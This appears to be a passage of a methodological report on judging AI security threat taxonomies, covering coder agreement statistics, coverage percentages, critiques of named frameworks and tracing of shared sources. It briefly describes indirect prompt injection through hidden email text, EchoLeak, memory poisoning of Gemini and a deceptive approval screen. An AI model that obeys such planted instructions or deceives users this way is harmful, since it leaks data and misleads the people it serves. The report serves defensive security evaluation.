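MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue handles levels differently, dividing many of its techniques into sub-techniques. Phishing, for example, is T1566, with T1566.001 for hostile attachments and T1566.002 for hostile links. ATLAS uses the same numbering, so the white-letter email's code, AML.T0051.001, identifies both prompt injection and its indirect form. A reviewer who knows only that an injection happened can record the parent technique, and one who also knows the route can record the sub-technique. This choice suits incident reports, which often lack details. It would suit CWE less well, because reviewers map a flaw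 to CWE to find its specific cause.

When attacks are classified at more than one level, reviewers need to say which level a result refers to. If one reviewer chooses direct prompt injection and another chooses indirect, they agree on the technique but not on the sub-technique. Similarly, a framework can cover an attack at the technique level but contain nothing specific to the sub-technique.

A hierarchy also works only if each entry is a kind of the entry above it. *Reference-Free Evaluation of Taxonomies* automates this check by having a language model judge whether the lower entry's definition implies that it is a type of the upper one. For example, "bread" filed under "beverage" should fail the check. The method gives more weight to errors near the top, which misplace everything underneath. A person can check a short framework by reading each entry alongside the one above it.

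### A worked example of inter-coder agreement

If two competent people can't put the same case in the same class, the framework's classes are too fine, too vague or too similar. The percentage of cases on which they agree is a poor measure, because two people who choose at random will also agree sometimes, especially if one class is much more common than the rest. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

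**κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

Chance agreement is the share of cases on which the two raters would agree if each assigned classes at random, using each class as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two reviewers separately classify 60 cases relevant to the office assistant. The figures are illustrative.

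| | B: prompt injection | B: excessive agency | B: supply chain | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: prompt injection | 24 | 6 | 0 | 30 |
| A: excessive agency | 3 | 16 | 1 | 20 |
| A: supply chain | 0 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Total for B | 27 | 24 | 9 | 60 |

The two reviewers agree on 24 + 16 + 8 = 48 of the 60 cases, or 0.80. Chance agreement is the product of their totals for each class, summed across the classes and divided by 60²: (30 × 27 + 20 × 24 + 10 × 9) ÷ 3,600 = 0.383. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.383) ÷ (1 − 0.383), or about 0.68, so the framework narrowly fails the company's requirement of 0.7.

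Nine of the twelve disagreements in the table are between prompt injection and excessive agency. Merging those two classes would raise kappa to about 0.81, but the merged class would fail the split test. A team reduces excessive agency by removing permissions, which it may need to do even if no attacker sends an email. A better remedy is a written rule, such as "choose prompt injection whenever outside text gave the instruction", followed by a test on fresh cases.

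An evaluator should also calculate kappa for each serious threat, because a high overall score can hide disagreement about a rare one. Suppose the reviewers check 100 cases for false entries planted in the assistant's notes. Reviewer A finds them in one case, reviewer B finds them in two others, and they agree that the remaining 97 have none. Their raw agreement is 97 per cent, but kappa is slightly below zero because they never agreed that the threat was present.

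Cohen's kappa is for two coders, while Krippendorff's alpha also works with more coders and with missing answers. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Jiao and colleagues apply Krippendorff's usual thresholds, which allow firm conclusions above 0.80 and tentative ones between 0.67 and 0.80. The company's requirement of 0.7 is therefore fairly lenient, which seems acceptable for a design review but not for published incident figures.

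### What is known about agreement on AI incidents

Jiao and colleagues measured how well their coders agreed on 150 of their incidents before the coders discussed their differences. Alpha was 0.73 for the type of harm and 0.67 for what had gone wrong in the system, so Jiao and colleagues call all their findings about failures provisional. The coders agreed least where the classes are open to dispute, for example between improper and malicious use.

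Coders don't necessarily agree less when a framework has more classes. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.89 for four causes of failure in services that run AI models, based on 31 incidents that were labelled twice. Cemri and colleagues reached 0.88 with fourteen classes of failure in multi-agent systems, according to *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). These studies used different cases and coders, so they can't show what produces agreement, but they make it doubtful that a framework with many classes must be unreliable.

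Clear boundaries between classes probably matter more than the number of classes. *HarmPot* (2024) studied how likely social media posts are to lead to harm offline. In the first round, agreement on the degree of harm was 0.25. The researchers then merged overlapping categories, such as race, ethnicity and nationality, added new ones and clarified the instructions. Agreement rose to 0.53, which is still low. They made these changes together, so it is unclear how much the merging contributed.

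Disagreements also help repair definitions. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, had volunteers label the same incidents, looked for differences in their labels, and adjusted the definitions week by week. The resulting taxonomy has nine main classes and 69 subclasses. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, wrote rules for the most likely overlaps in their taxonomy of responses to AI incidents. For instance, if a regulator orders a company to change how it manages AI, the order belongs in one category and the company's internal changes in another. But they didn't include these rules in the instructions for the language model that classified the incidents. An evaluator should check that coders received the rules described in a framework's documentation.

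Small samples can make agreement look better than it is. In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), an outside engineer working only from the definitions of six classes gave 20 incidents the same labels as the author did. This is encouraging, especially since the engineer had flagged four as ambiguous. But two people who disagree on 14 per cent of such incidents in the long run would still have about a one in twenty chance of agreeing on all 20.

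To test whether people apply the codes consistently, a second person must also label the records without seeing the first person's labels. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) had a second person check all 487 of its records of agent failures. That person could see the existing labels, so the paper rightly reports no agreement figure. It gives each of the 451 records within the scope of OWASP's agentic list at least one of the list's codes, but a record may have several and the codes overlap, so this complete coverage is weak evidence that two people would choose the same code.

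Language models can now classify thousands of incidents cheaply, but their reliability varies greatly from class to class. Lambros and Wilson had three models vote on 6,639 incidents and compared the labels with human judgements. The models' prompt injection labels were right 93 per cent of the time, but their labels for weaknesses in vector stores, the databases that some assistants use to find relevant documents, were right 13 per cent of the time. Lambros and Wilson found that accuracy depended on how clearly an entry's definition distinguished it from similar entries. The models often confused exposing a system's hidden instructions with overriding them, partly because attackers frequently do the first to achieve the second.

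One classifier in the same analysis never labelled an incident "out of scope", although about 38 per cent of the human-checked incidents were. With a coder like that, any framework would score 100 per cent coverage. Evaluators should therefore include some cases that are clearly out of scope and check that the coders, human or machine, reject them.

There is little evidence on whether most AI incident taxonomies have the right level of detail, because few people have applied them to many incidents. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed a public collection of reported AI harms when it held more than 750 incidents. Of these, 214 had labels from one of the database's two main taxonomies and 188 had labels from the other. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues,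 2026) found that contributors still filled in such labels inconsistently. Better definitions can't remove all disagreement. Paeth and colleagues, who help run the database, point out that public reports often omit the cause or the technical details, so coders have to guess.

### A taxonomy that fitted all 133 incidents

*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) sorts threats to AI systems into nine classes: misuse, poisoning, privacy, adversarial, biases, unreliable outputs, drift, supply chain and IP threat. Huwyler tested the classes on 133 incidents from the AI Incident Database and found a class for every one, so the taxonomy's completeness is 1 by the usual measure, the fraction of incidents that fit a class.

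The incidents were far from evenly spread, however. Huwyler put 81 under misuse, 36 under unreliable outputs and 7 under supply chain, and doesn't break down the other nine. A way to summarise this is the effective number of classes, which is the number of equally common classes that would give the same spread. It comes from Shannon entropy, H, where p is the share of cases in each class:

**H = −Σ p ln p, and effective number of classes = e^H**

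The effective number of classes would be nine if the 133 incidents were spread evenly and one if they were all in the same class. The three reported classes have shares of 0.609, 0.271 and 0.053, and they contribute 0.302, 0.354 and 0.155 to the entropy, or 0.811 together. The nine remaining incidents add 0.18 if they all belong to one class and about 0.30 if they are spread evenly over the other six. The total entropy is therefore between 0.99 and 1.11, and the effective number of classes is between 2.7 and 3.0, so the nine classes separate these incidents about as finely as three equally common classes would.

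A low effective number isn't necessarily a fault, since most reported incidents may be of two kinds. Huwyler suggests that biases and drift have low counts because companies rarely disclose such failures. But the figure shows which class to examine first, and misuse clearly fails the split test. It includes prompt injection, deepfakes, disinformation and employees' use of unapproved AI tools. The white-letter email and a faked phone call need separate defences, because limiting the office assistant's permissions does nothing about the call and verifying callers does nothing about the email. Huwyler divides the nine classes into 53 narrower threats, many specific enough to suggest a defence. But the published counts cover only the main classes, so a company can't tell whether any of the 81 cases involved prompt injection.

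The definitions also make the perfect score less surprising. Misuse covers the use of AI for unintended, unethical or malicious purposes, and unreliable outputs covers illogical or false results that occur without outside manipulation. Most of what newspapers report about AI could fit into one of these two classes. They nearly divide all cases by whether somebody meant harm, so high coverage is almost guaranteed.

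Some of the narrower threats also overlap or are in the wrong class. "Tainted open-source models" is under poisoning and "compromised pre-trained model" is under supply chain, but a company would respond to both by checking where a model came from before using it, so they could be merged. "Query flooding" is under adversarial threats, which Huwyler defines as inputs designed to mislead or confuse a model. Flooding a model with requests overloads it, so this threat doesn't fit that definition.

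Huwyler reports no second coder or measure of agreement. Because so many incidents fall into two classes, two coders assigning classes at random in the same proportions would agree about 45 per cent of the time. To reach a kappa of 0.8, two coders would have to agree on about 89 per cent of the incidents.

The test was also not fully independent of the taxonomy. Huwyler had already used the AI Incident Database, along with OWASP's assessments, to rank the threats within each class by how common they were. This overlap is less serious than testing a taxonomy on the labels it was built from, because ranking threats doesn't guarantee that new incidents will fit the classes. But the test doesn't show how well the classes would fit incidents from another source.

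The paper also describes its test data inconsistently. Its methods section describes incidents in production systems from 2019 to 2025, most commonly unreliable outputs and biases. Its results section describes incidents reported between 30 May and 17 November 2025, in which misuse was by far the most common problem and bias was rare. Late reports of old incidents might explain the different dates, but not the different ranking. Until Huwyler clarifies which description is correct, the 100 per cent figure is weak evidence even for these nine broad classes, and no evidence that the 53 narrower threats are complete.

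### Exclusive, exhaustive and still informative

Huwyler's results raise the more general question of whether an incident taxonomy can give every incident exactly one class without becoming too coarse to be informative. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) pose this question in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* but leave it open.

An "other" class makes a taxonomy exhaustive at any level of detail, but the class grows with every incident that fits nowhere else. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of a taxonomy based on AI methods and designed before the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It would now put most incidents under "other". Only tests on new incidents can show how small the share of unplaced cases can stay while the other classes remain narrow enough to use.

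Exclusiveness is harder, since some incidents fit several entries at once. Lambros and Wilson give the example of a deepfake video that spreads political disinformation. It is misleading content, it is a deliberate abuse of AI, and it works through images, each of which was a separate candidate entry. Their human reviewers also found such cases hard to settle. A rule could assign them all to one entry, but that choice would be a convention and would lower the counts for the other entries.

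A partial solution is to ask separate questions about each case. Sidhu and colleagues note that some taxonomies classify why an incident happened and others what harm it did, and that a database can use both. The white-letter email could have one value for its route (incoming email), one for the failure (the model followed instructions in data) and one for the result (disclosed prices). The values within each set can then be mutually exclusive without losing detail.

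Classifying each case by route, failure and result makes it harder for reviewers to agree. If two reviewers agree on each question nine times in ten, and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on all three only about 73 per cent of the time. Six routes, five failures and four results would also make 120 combinations, most of them empty. The design review doesn't need this scheme, since it already lets a case belong to several classes. If the company later counts incidents, it should choose one of the questions to count by and test how often reviewers agree on it.

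## Mapping coverage and computing a percentage

A claim such as "this framework covers 65 per cent of agent threats" compares the framework with a chosen list of threats, called the reference list. The number of threats on that list is the denominator of the percentage. In coverage mapping, a reviewer records which of the framework's entries address each threat and how strongly. Decisions made before calculating the percentage can change it by tens of percentage points, even when the framework stays the same.

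### From two lists to a matrix

The evaluator first chooses a reference list, which could be another published framework, the attacks in an incident database, or threats that the team has derived from its own system. Coverage of another framework mostly measures how far two groups of experts agree, and it will be high if one group copied from the other. If the list comes from an incident database, the percentage covers only attacks that somebody noticed and reported. The office assistant's design team would learn most from threats derived from its own system. The evaluator should always settle on an edition of the list and remove out-of-scope items before the mapping starts, because anyone who removes items afterwards can see which deletions would raise the percentage.

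Both lists then need the same level of detail. When Hosseini Moghaddam and colleagues combined datasets for their taxonomy of online abuse, they merged redundant or misspelled labels, split labels that expressed several characteristics, and flattened multi-level labels. Security lists have the same three problems. "Indirect injection" and "hostile instructions in retrieved content" may be one threat under two names. "Prompt injection leading to data theft" combines a method with a result. A list that includes both a technique and its sub-techniques would count one attack twice.

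For each threat and each framework entry that might address it, the reviewer records how the two are related, how strong the match is, and which passage supports the judgement. The threat can equal the entry, be a subset of it (the entry covers this threat and others), be a superset of it (the entry covers only part of the threat), partly overlap with it, or have no relation to it. A simple scale is enough for strength: 1 if the passage describes the threat specifically enough to suggest a design change, 0.5 if it covers only part of the threat or covers it in general terms, and 0 if it does neither.

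Reviewers cannot infer the strength from the relation. The white-letter email is a subset of "information disclosure", which looks like complete coverage, but the strength is 0.5 at best because that class is too broad to suggest a defence. Having to quote a passage helps reviewers judge the strength, because they can easily feel that a framework more or less deals with false entries in an assistant's notes without finding a sentence that does. They should also write "none" when they find nothing, because a blank could mean that nobody looked.

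A second person then repeats a sample of the rows without seeing the first person's answers. The sample should include some rows marked "none", since those are where an overlooked passage would show up. It is better to calculate agreement on the best strength for each threat than on every pair. With 60 threats and ten classes there are 600 pairs, most of them obviously unrelated, and agreement on those will make the two reviewers look more reliable than they are.

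### NIST's rules for mapping documents

Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) set out a formal version of this procedure in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (NIST IR 8477), which is mainly for people who map other documents to NIST publications. They object that many existing mappings pair two entries without stating how they are related. If a table links one standard's "identity governance" to another's "account management", the reader has to work out whether the two are equivalent or whether one is a component or a prerequisite of the other.

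Some official tables still don't distinguish full matches from partial ones. NIST (2025) hosts a crosswalk, a table that maps the entries of one framework to those of another, between its Generative AI Profile and AI Verify, Singapore's framework for testing AI systems. It places one NIST entry, GV-1.2-001, beside two entries on transparency and one on data governance, with nothing to distinguish the three matches. According to NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* page, which credits the table to Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, NIST staff check submissions against NIST's posting requirements. Such a table helps a reviewer find passages to read, but it can't supply the numerator of a coverage figure because it doesn't show which pairs are full matches.

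Scarfone and colleagues ask mappers to write down five assumptions before they start: who will use the mapping, why, what types of entry it connects, in which direction it runs and how exhaustive it will be. For the office assistant, the note might read: "Design engineers need to know which threats on our list match a framework class that suggests a design change. We map from our list to the framework and record only direct matches." Almost any two security entries have some connection, so counting tenuous connections would push coverage towards 100 per cent.

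The mapper then chooses a mapping style. A concept crosswalk records only that two entries are related, and a structural mapping records which entries belong under which others. A supportive mapping records how achieving one entry helps achieve another, for instance as an example of it or a prerequisite for it. A set theory mapping classifies the relationship between two entries as equal, subset, superset, intersects or none, so it is the natural choice for comparing two lists of threats.

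Each set theory relation also needs a rationale: syntactic (based on the wording), semantic (based on the meaning) or functional (based on what happens when somebody carries out the two entries). The choice of rationale can change the relation. For example, NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and Privacy Framework have nearly identical entries on managing identities and credentials, except that one has "users" where the other has "individuals". The entries only intersect when compared by wording, but they are equal in meaning if both documents use those words for the same people. It makes sense to compare threats by meaning, since two committees can easily give the same attack different names.

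An evaluator can't join a published table that maps A to B with another that maps B to C and count the result as coverage of A by C, because overlap doesn't carry over from one mapping to the next. Subset relations do carry over: if a threat is a subset of class B, and B is a subset of class C, then the threat is a subset of C. But "information disclosure" overlaps with both prompt injection and emails accidentally sent to the wrong customer, and an accident with no attacker is not a prompt injection.

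Scarfone and colleagues recommend first mapping a representative sample and asking other experts to review it, which should expose a bad choice of style before anyone maps all 600 pairs. They also suggest examining pairs in the opposite direction. In a coverage study, this can reveal a framework class that matches nothing on the reference list, which may mean the list has a gap.

IR 8477 doesn't fully suit AI security. Its set theory style includes no measure of strength, and IR 8477 acknowledges that its approach offers no way to map a technology's components to catalogued threats and countermeasures. But mappers can add what they need. For example, the Secure Controls Framework, a catalogue of controls, publishes a mapping for NIST's Generative AI Profile that gives a rationale, a relation and a number for strength. It records one control on written operating procedures with the rationale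 "functional", the relation "intersects with" and a strength of 5.

### Three formulas and a small matrix

Let N be the number of threats on the reference list, sᵢ the strength of the best match for threat i, and wᵢ a weight for the harm that the threat could do. There are three common-sense ways to turn the matrix into a percentage:

**plain coverage = threats whose strength reaches a chosen threshold ÷ N**

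**strength-weighted coverage = Σ sᵢ ÷ N**

**risk-weighted coverage = Σ wᵢsᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ**

All three use the best match for each threat rather than the sum of its matches, because two passages that each cover half of a threat may cover the same half.

Suppose the team checks a small invented framework against eight threats to the office assistant. The strengths and weights are also invented, and each weight is the threat's percentage share of total expected harm.

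| Threat | Relation to the nearest class | Strength | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile instruction in an email | Subset of "prompt injection" | 1 | 25 |
| Hostile instruction in a customer's document | Subset of "prompt injection" | 1 | 10 |
| Hostile instruction in a code file | Subset of "prompt injection" | 1 | 5 |
| Proposed code change that installs a malicious package | Equal to "malicious package in generated code" | 1 | 10 |
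| Hidden flaw in the supplied model | Superset of "poisoned training data" | 0.5 | 5 |
| False entry in the notes | Overlaps with "prompt injection" | 0.5 | 10 |
| Employee reaches files closed to her | Overlaps with "excessive agency" | 0.5 | 5 |
| Email with the wrong customer's prices | None | 0 | 30 |

Four of the eight threats have a strength of 1, so plain coverage is 50 per cent if only full matches count and 88 per cent if partial matches count too. Strength-weighted coverage is 5.5 ÷ 8, or 69 per cent. Risk-weighted coverage is lower, at 60 per cent, because the threat with no class has the largest weight.

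Now suppose the team rearranges the reference list and leaves the framework alone.

| Reference list | Threats | Plain, full matches only | Plain, any match | Strength-weighted | Risk-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 50% | 88% | 69% | 60% |
| Email instruction split into white text, one-point type and text behind a picture | 10 | 60% | 90% | 75% | 60% |
| Three hostile-instruction threats merged into one | 6 | 33% | 83% | 58% | 60% |
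| The same merger, with the wrong-prices email split into wrong prices, wrong attachment and wrong recipient | 8 | 25% | 63% | 44% | 60% |

Across the lists, coverage by full matches ranges from 25 to 60 per cent. The original list and the last one both contain eight threats, so a reader who checked only the length would not notice the change. If c of N threats have full matches, splitting one of those into k parts raises coverage from c/N to (c + k − 1)/(N + k − 1). Splitting an uncovered threat lowers it to c/(N + k − 1).

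Rearranging the list can also reverse a ranking. A second framework might fully cover the malicious package, the hidden flaw and the wrong-prices email, and nothing else. It would cover three threats on the original list, compared with the first framework's four, but five on the last list, compared with the first framework's two.

Risk-weighted coverage stays at 60 per cent throughout because the team added the weights together when it merged threats and divided them when it split threats. The formula has this advantage only if the weights are treated as shares of a fixed total. If reviewers rate every row from 1 to 5, a threat split into three gets three ratings and counts about three times as much. The weights are also partly guesswork, so an evaluator should publish the unweighted counts too.

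The original eight threats are the most defensible list for a design review, because they separate hostile instructions by route but not by how the attacker hides the text. With only eight threats, changing one judgement moves plain coverage by 12.5 percentage points, and "four covered fully, three partly and one not at all" is more informative than "50 per cent". Whichever version of the list is used to calculate the percentage, the framework fails to meet this company's requirement to cover the wrong-prices email, one of the five scenarios in its acceptance statements.

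### A study of 193 threats and 16 frameworks

In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) scored 16 frameworks in this way against 193 threats to systems in which several agents share memory and delegate work to one another. They published the study in March 2026 through Crew Scaler, an organisation with non-profit status pending, in response to a NIST request for information.

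The team built the reference list with generative AI. They first compiled a technical description of multi-agent systems in 86 chapters, then prompted a model to look for threats in each component, connection and way of operating, which produced about 1,700 candidates. A professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI did an initial review to check whether the candidates were technically sound, within scope and distinct from known risks. The team revised or removed those that failed, and organised the risks into 193 main items in nine categories. One of the threats is an approval screen that asks the user to approve "update customer record" but conceals a direct change to a live database.

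Each framework received a score for each item: 1 for minimal guidance, 2 for moderate or indirect coverage, and 3 for direct and specific mitigation. Nguyen and colleagues count an item as covered if it scores at least 2. The last column of this table shows the result of applying the strength-weighted formula to their figures, with scores of 1, 2 and 3 converted to strengths of 0, 0.5 and 1.

| Framework | Score 2 or 3 | Score 3 | Strength-weighted |
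|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP's agentic work, including its Top 10 for Agentic Applications | 65.3% | 14.5% | 40% |
| Generative AI toolkit of the US Defense Department's digital and AI office | 62.2% | 4.7% | 33% |
| ATFAA-SHIELD, a threat model and set of controls for agents | 62.2% | 3.1% | 33% |
| MITRE ATLAS | 52.8% | 9.8% | 31% |

OWASP leads on every measure in the table, but its 65.3 per cent is mostly indirect coverage. It covers 126 items, only 28 of them directly and specifically. None of the four frameworks gives specific help with most of these threats. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework reaches 48.7 per cent at score 2 or above, and the lowest of the 16 frameworks reaches 6.2 per cent.

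How Nguyen and colleagues built the list affects all these figures. Their prompts required the model to explain how each threat differed from those already documented for single AI systems, so that the list would not repeat what NIST publications already addressed. This is reasonable in a study of new threats, but it excludes many threats that older frameworks would have covered. The 48.7 per cent is therefore not an estimate of how much of AI security as a whole is covered by NIST's framework.

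The categories also differ greatly in size. Data leakage, trust exploitation and non-determinism (when a system can behave differently on the same input) have 34 items each and together make up 53 per cent of the list. Injection has seven, or under 4 per cent, although prompt injection tops OWASP's LLM list. If the nine categories counted equally, OWASP's strength-weighted coverage would rise from 40 to about 44 per cent.

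Some items should probably be merged or removed. The threat that an assistant runs tools invisibly when it makes inline suggestions appears under two main items. Another main item, "Other Multi-Agent Trust Exploitation Risks", is one of five for which no framework scores above 1. This is another "other" class, and because it counts in the denominator, it lowers every framework's coverage. It would be hard for any framework to give specific guidance on a threat that the list doesn't specify. Three more of the five concern particular planning algorithms, which matter only to companies whose agents use them.

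There is little evidence that the scores are reliable. The method produced 3,088 of them (193 items for each of 16 frameworks), but its description mentions neither a second scorer nor a measure of agreement. The denominator also varies. For one Defense Department strategy, Nguyen and colleagues report 27 moderate scores out of 174 rather than 193, which would make its coverage 15.5 instead of 14.0 per cent. The difference is small, but it suggests that somebody changed the list partway through the work.

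Finally, the scale gives frameworks credit for mitigating threats rather than mentioning them. A framework that describes a threat precisely but offers no remedy may score lower than one that never names the threat but contains a relevant control. ATLAS's score of 52.8 per cent therefore doesn't show which threats it lists.

### The claim that no framework covers a majority

According to the study's abstract, "No reviewed framework achieves majority coverage of any single category." This cannot be true at the threshold that gives OWASP 65.3 per cent. Overall coverage is the average of coverage in the nine categories, weighted by their size, so OWASP must cover at least 65.3 per cent of some category. A framework that covered no more than half of each category could cover at most 95 of the 193 items, and OWASP covers 126. Four other frameworks also cover more than half of the full list, so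 each must cover a majority of some category.

We can locate some of these majorities from the published averages. Each item scores from 1 to 3, so the share of items that score 2 or more is at least (mean − 1) ÷ 2. OWASP averages 2.12 on the 16 memory poisoning items, so it covers at least nine of them.

The threshold might be stricter, since the abstract gives 2 as the "expected minimal average score". But the sentence would still be false, because the best framework averages at least 2.00 in six of the nine categories. The sentence could be true if coverage required a score of 3, but the averages aren't enough to tell. For example, a mean of 2.14 on the seven injection items could come from four 3s and three 1s, in which case a majority of the items would be covered, or from one 3 and six 2s, in which case only one would be.

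The most likely source of the sentence is a figure caption in the analysis, which states that no category reaches a mean of 1.6 across all 16 frameworks, the level "where a majority of frameworks provide meaningful coverage". That claim is about the frameworks taken together, but the abstract seems to apply it to each framework separately.

The scores don't fully support even the caption's version. Memory poisoning has the highest mean, 1.578. That mean is consistent with a majority of its scores being 2 or more (57.8 per cent, if every score is 1 or 2) or with a much smaller share (28.9 per cent, if every score is 1 or 3). The results worth citing from this part of the study are for the weakest categories, where the means are low enough to establish that at most 23 per cent of the scores for non-determinism, 34 per cent for data leakage and 37 per cent for trust exploitation are 2 or more.

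### Filled and empty cells in the OWASP crosswalk

OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*, released on 1 September 2026, maps 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including ATLAS, the EU AI Act, and NIST and ISO documents. OWASP suggests using it to find controls for a particular risk and to assess gaps in coverage.

In *GenAI Security Crosswalk*, the project's introductory file, Guilherme Junior describes how contributors made an earlier edition, from April 2026. That edition had 41 entries: the ten LLM risks, the ten agentic risks and 21 risks to data. For each combination of a risk list and a framework, a file lists which of the framework's controls address each vulnerability. New contributors work from a shared template. Scripts then convert the files into a database and generate a gap report for each framework, and a website displays a matrix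 whose cells open to show the controls. An automatic check of sections, links and counts can catch a missing entry, but it can't detect a control that has little to do with the threat.

A filled cell shows that a contributor found at least one control in the framework that seemed relevant to the vulnerability. The control may address only a small part of the threat, and the framework may not mention the threat at all. For example, a general rule about access rights could fill the prompt injection cell for a framework written before prompt injection existed. A filled cell also doesn't show that a company has put the control in place, or that the control would work against an attack.

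An empty cell is ambiguous too. The framework may have no relevant control, a contributor may have judged the connection too weak to record, or nobody may have done the work. In the April edition, contributors had mapped the LLM list to STRIDE, a method that sorts threats into six categories, but not the agentic list. Readers can't tell from this gap whether STRIDE is useful for agents. A crosswalk meant to measure coverage would need separate marks for "examined, none found" and "not examined".

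Counting filled cells would be a poor way to measure completeness, because one relevant control is enough to fill a cell. According to Guilherme Junior, the April edition maps each of its 41 entries to controls in 20 frameworks. Each of those frameworks would therefore have plain coverage of 100 per cent, including ATLAS and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which Nguyen and colleagues put at 52.8 and 48.7 per cent. The two sets of figures use different reference lists and different thresholds for counting an entry as covered.

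The project's website also gives companies a score. A company selects the frameworks it implements and sees its gaps. The website labels the result "self-assessed" if the company has only ticked boxes and "tool-validated" once evidence, such as the output of attack tools, backs at least 20 entries. The April edition has 41 entries, so a company could earn the "tool-validated" label with no evidence for 21 of them.

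The office assistant's team can still use the crosswalk as an index. For the white-letter email, it would look up prompt injection, find the controls listed for the framework under review, and read them in the original document. If the text calls for limiting what an agent may do after it reads outside content, the team can quote that passage and record a strength of 1. If the text calls only for appropriate access controls, the team should record 0.5 at most, even though the crosswalk would show a filled cell in both cases.

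## Tracing whether the sources are independent

The threat lists in five frameworks may amount to one observation if the frameworks share authors, cite each other or rely on the same incident reports. Agreement among them is then weaker evidence than it would be if five groups had compiled their lists separately. This applies both to concluding that a threat is real because all five include it and to concluding that a threat can't matter much because all five omit it.

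### How a shared origin inflates confidence

Suppose the office assistant's team thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a proposed attack would work against its system. All the numbers in this example are illustrative. An independent committee would list a workable attack 80 per cent of the time and an unworkable one 20 per cent of the time, so each independent listing multiplies the odds by four:

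**odds after = odds before × 4ᵏ**

Here k is the number of independent listings, and the odds start at 1 to 4. Five independent listings raise the odds to 256 to 1, a probability of 99.6 per cent. But if four committees copied the entry from the fifth without checking it, k is only 1 and the probability is 50 per cent. If the listings had two separate origins, k would be 2 and the probability would be 80 per cent.

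Copying does more damage when you want to know which threats the lists leave out. Suppose there are 200 real threats and each committee overlooks 30 per cent of them. If five committees worked independently, the chance that all of them would overlook a given threat is 0.24 per cent (0.3⁵), so on average less than one threat would be missing from all five lists. If four of them copied the first, all five lists would omit the same 60 threats. Real committees fall between these extremes, partly because even committees that have no contact with each other tend to overlook the same obscure threats.

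### The tracing procedure

The evaluator works through the framework one class at a time.

1. Find the earliest evidence. Follow the entry's references and the references in those sources, and compare older editions to see when the class first appeared.
2. Label the evidence. It is an incident if somebody suffered the attack, an experiment if researchers made the attack work on purpose, expert judgement if people only considered it likely or serious, and a copied entry if it came from another list.
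3. Merge entries that go back to the same incident, experiment, judgement or list.
4. Count the origins that remain, and report how many there are of each kind.

An entry with no traceable evidence should count as copied until someone finds a separate source for it. This rule is harsh, but a missing citation doesn't prove independence. OWASP's *AI Exchange Charter*, for example, lets anyone reuse the Exchange's text without attribution, so another publisher could legitimately copy whole passages without citing the Exchange.

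Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than similar wording, since two groups could easily choose the same words separately. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) uses the code AITech-1.3 for "Multi-Agent Prompt Injection" in the main text and for "Goal Manipulation" in the appendix. If another list repeats that mismatch, its makers almost certainly copied it.

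Shared authors alone are not a reason to merge two entries. If one person writes both using different experiments, the entries still provide two pieces of evidence that the attack works, but only one that people would independently give it its own class.

### Prompt injection and memory poisoning

The table traces indirect prompt injection, the threat behind the white-letter email, through the main OWASP, MITRE and NIST lists, Cisco's report and a recent academic framework. The academic framework, *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026), adapts the older STRIDE method to AI systems.

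| Entry | Evidence behind it | Label |
|---|---|---|
| NIST (2025), Indirect Prompt Injection | Research literature, conversations with experts, the authors' own research | Experiment |
| MITRE ATLAS, indirect form of LLM Prompt Injection | MITRE's label "demonstrated" | Experiment |
| OWASP LLM list (2026), Prompt Injection | A vote of practitioners, with incident data as a check | Expert judgement |
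| OWASP agentic list (2025), Agent Goal Hijack | The EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot | Experiment |
| Cisco, Indirect Prompt Injection | A review of the lists above | Copied, by default |
| STRIDE-AI, Alignment Bypass | A 2023 research paper and a new test | Copied, plus an experiment |

EchoLeak counts as an experiment because its entry in the public vulnerability register shows that the weakness existed, but not that an attacker used it. NIST's index lists indirect prompt injection under three headings, for attacks on availability, integrity and privacy, but all three have the code NISTAML.015, so they count as one entry.

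*Not what you've signed up for*, by Greshake and colleagues, is the 2023 paper that Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz cite for the threat. It covers compromising real applications through indirect prompt injection. The ATLAS entry dates from October 2023, and NIST reviewed the research literature. Under the default rule, both count as having the same origin as that early research unless their references lead to other experiments. EchoLeak is a separate origin because it concerns a different product and came to light two years later.

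Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz took the class of indirect injection from earlier work, but their new test is a third origin of evidence for it. They ran ten indirect injections three times each against a chatbot in a test environment and reported a 75 per cent success rate. That figure must be rounded, because 75 per cent of 30 runs isn't a whole number, but most of the attacks evidently worked.

The practitioners' vote doesn't count as an independent source, because the voters could have read about the same experiments, and prompt injection had already topped OWASP's two previous lists. The six entries therefore trace back to three origins. These are enough to establish that the attack works, since the experiments were on different systems.

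Memory poisoning, planting false information in what an assistant remembers, has less support. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) illustrates it with one attack on Google's Gemini. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) explains that the attacker supplies text designed to enter Gemini's long-term memory, and Gemini then gives wrong answers and follows the attacker's wishes weeks later.

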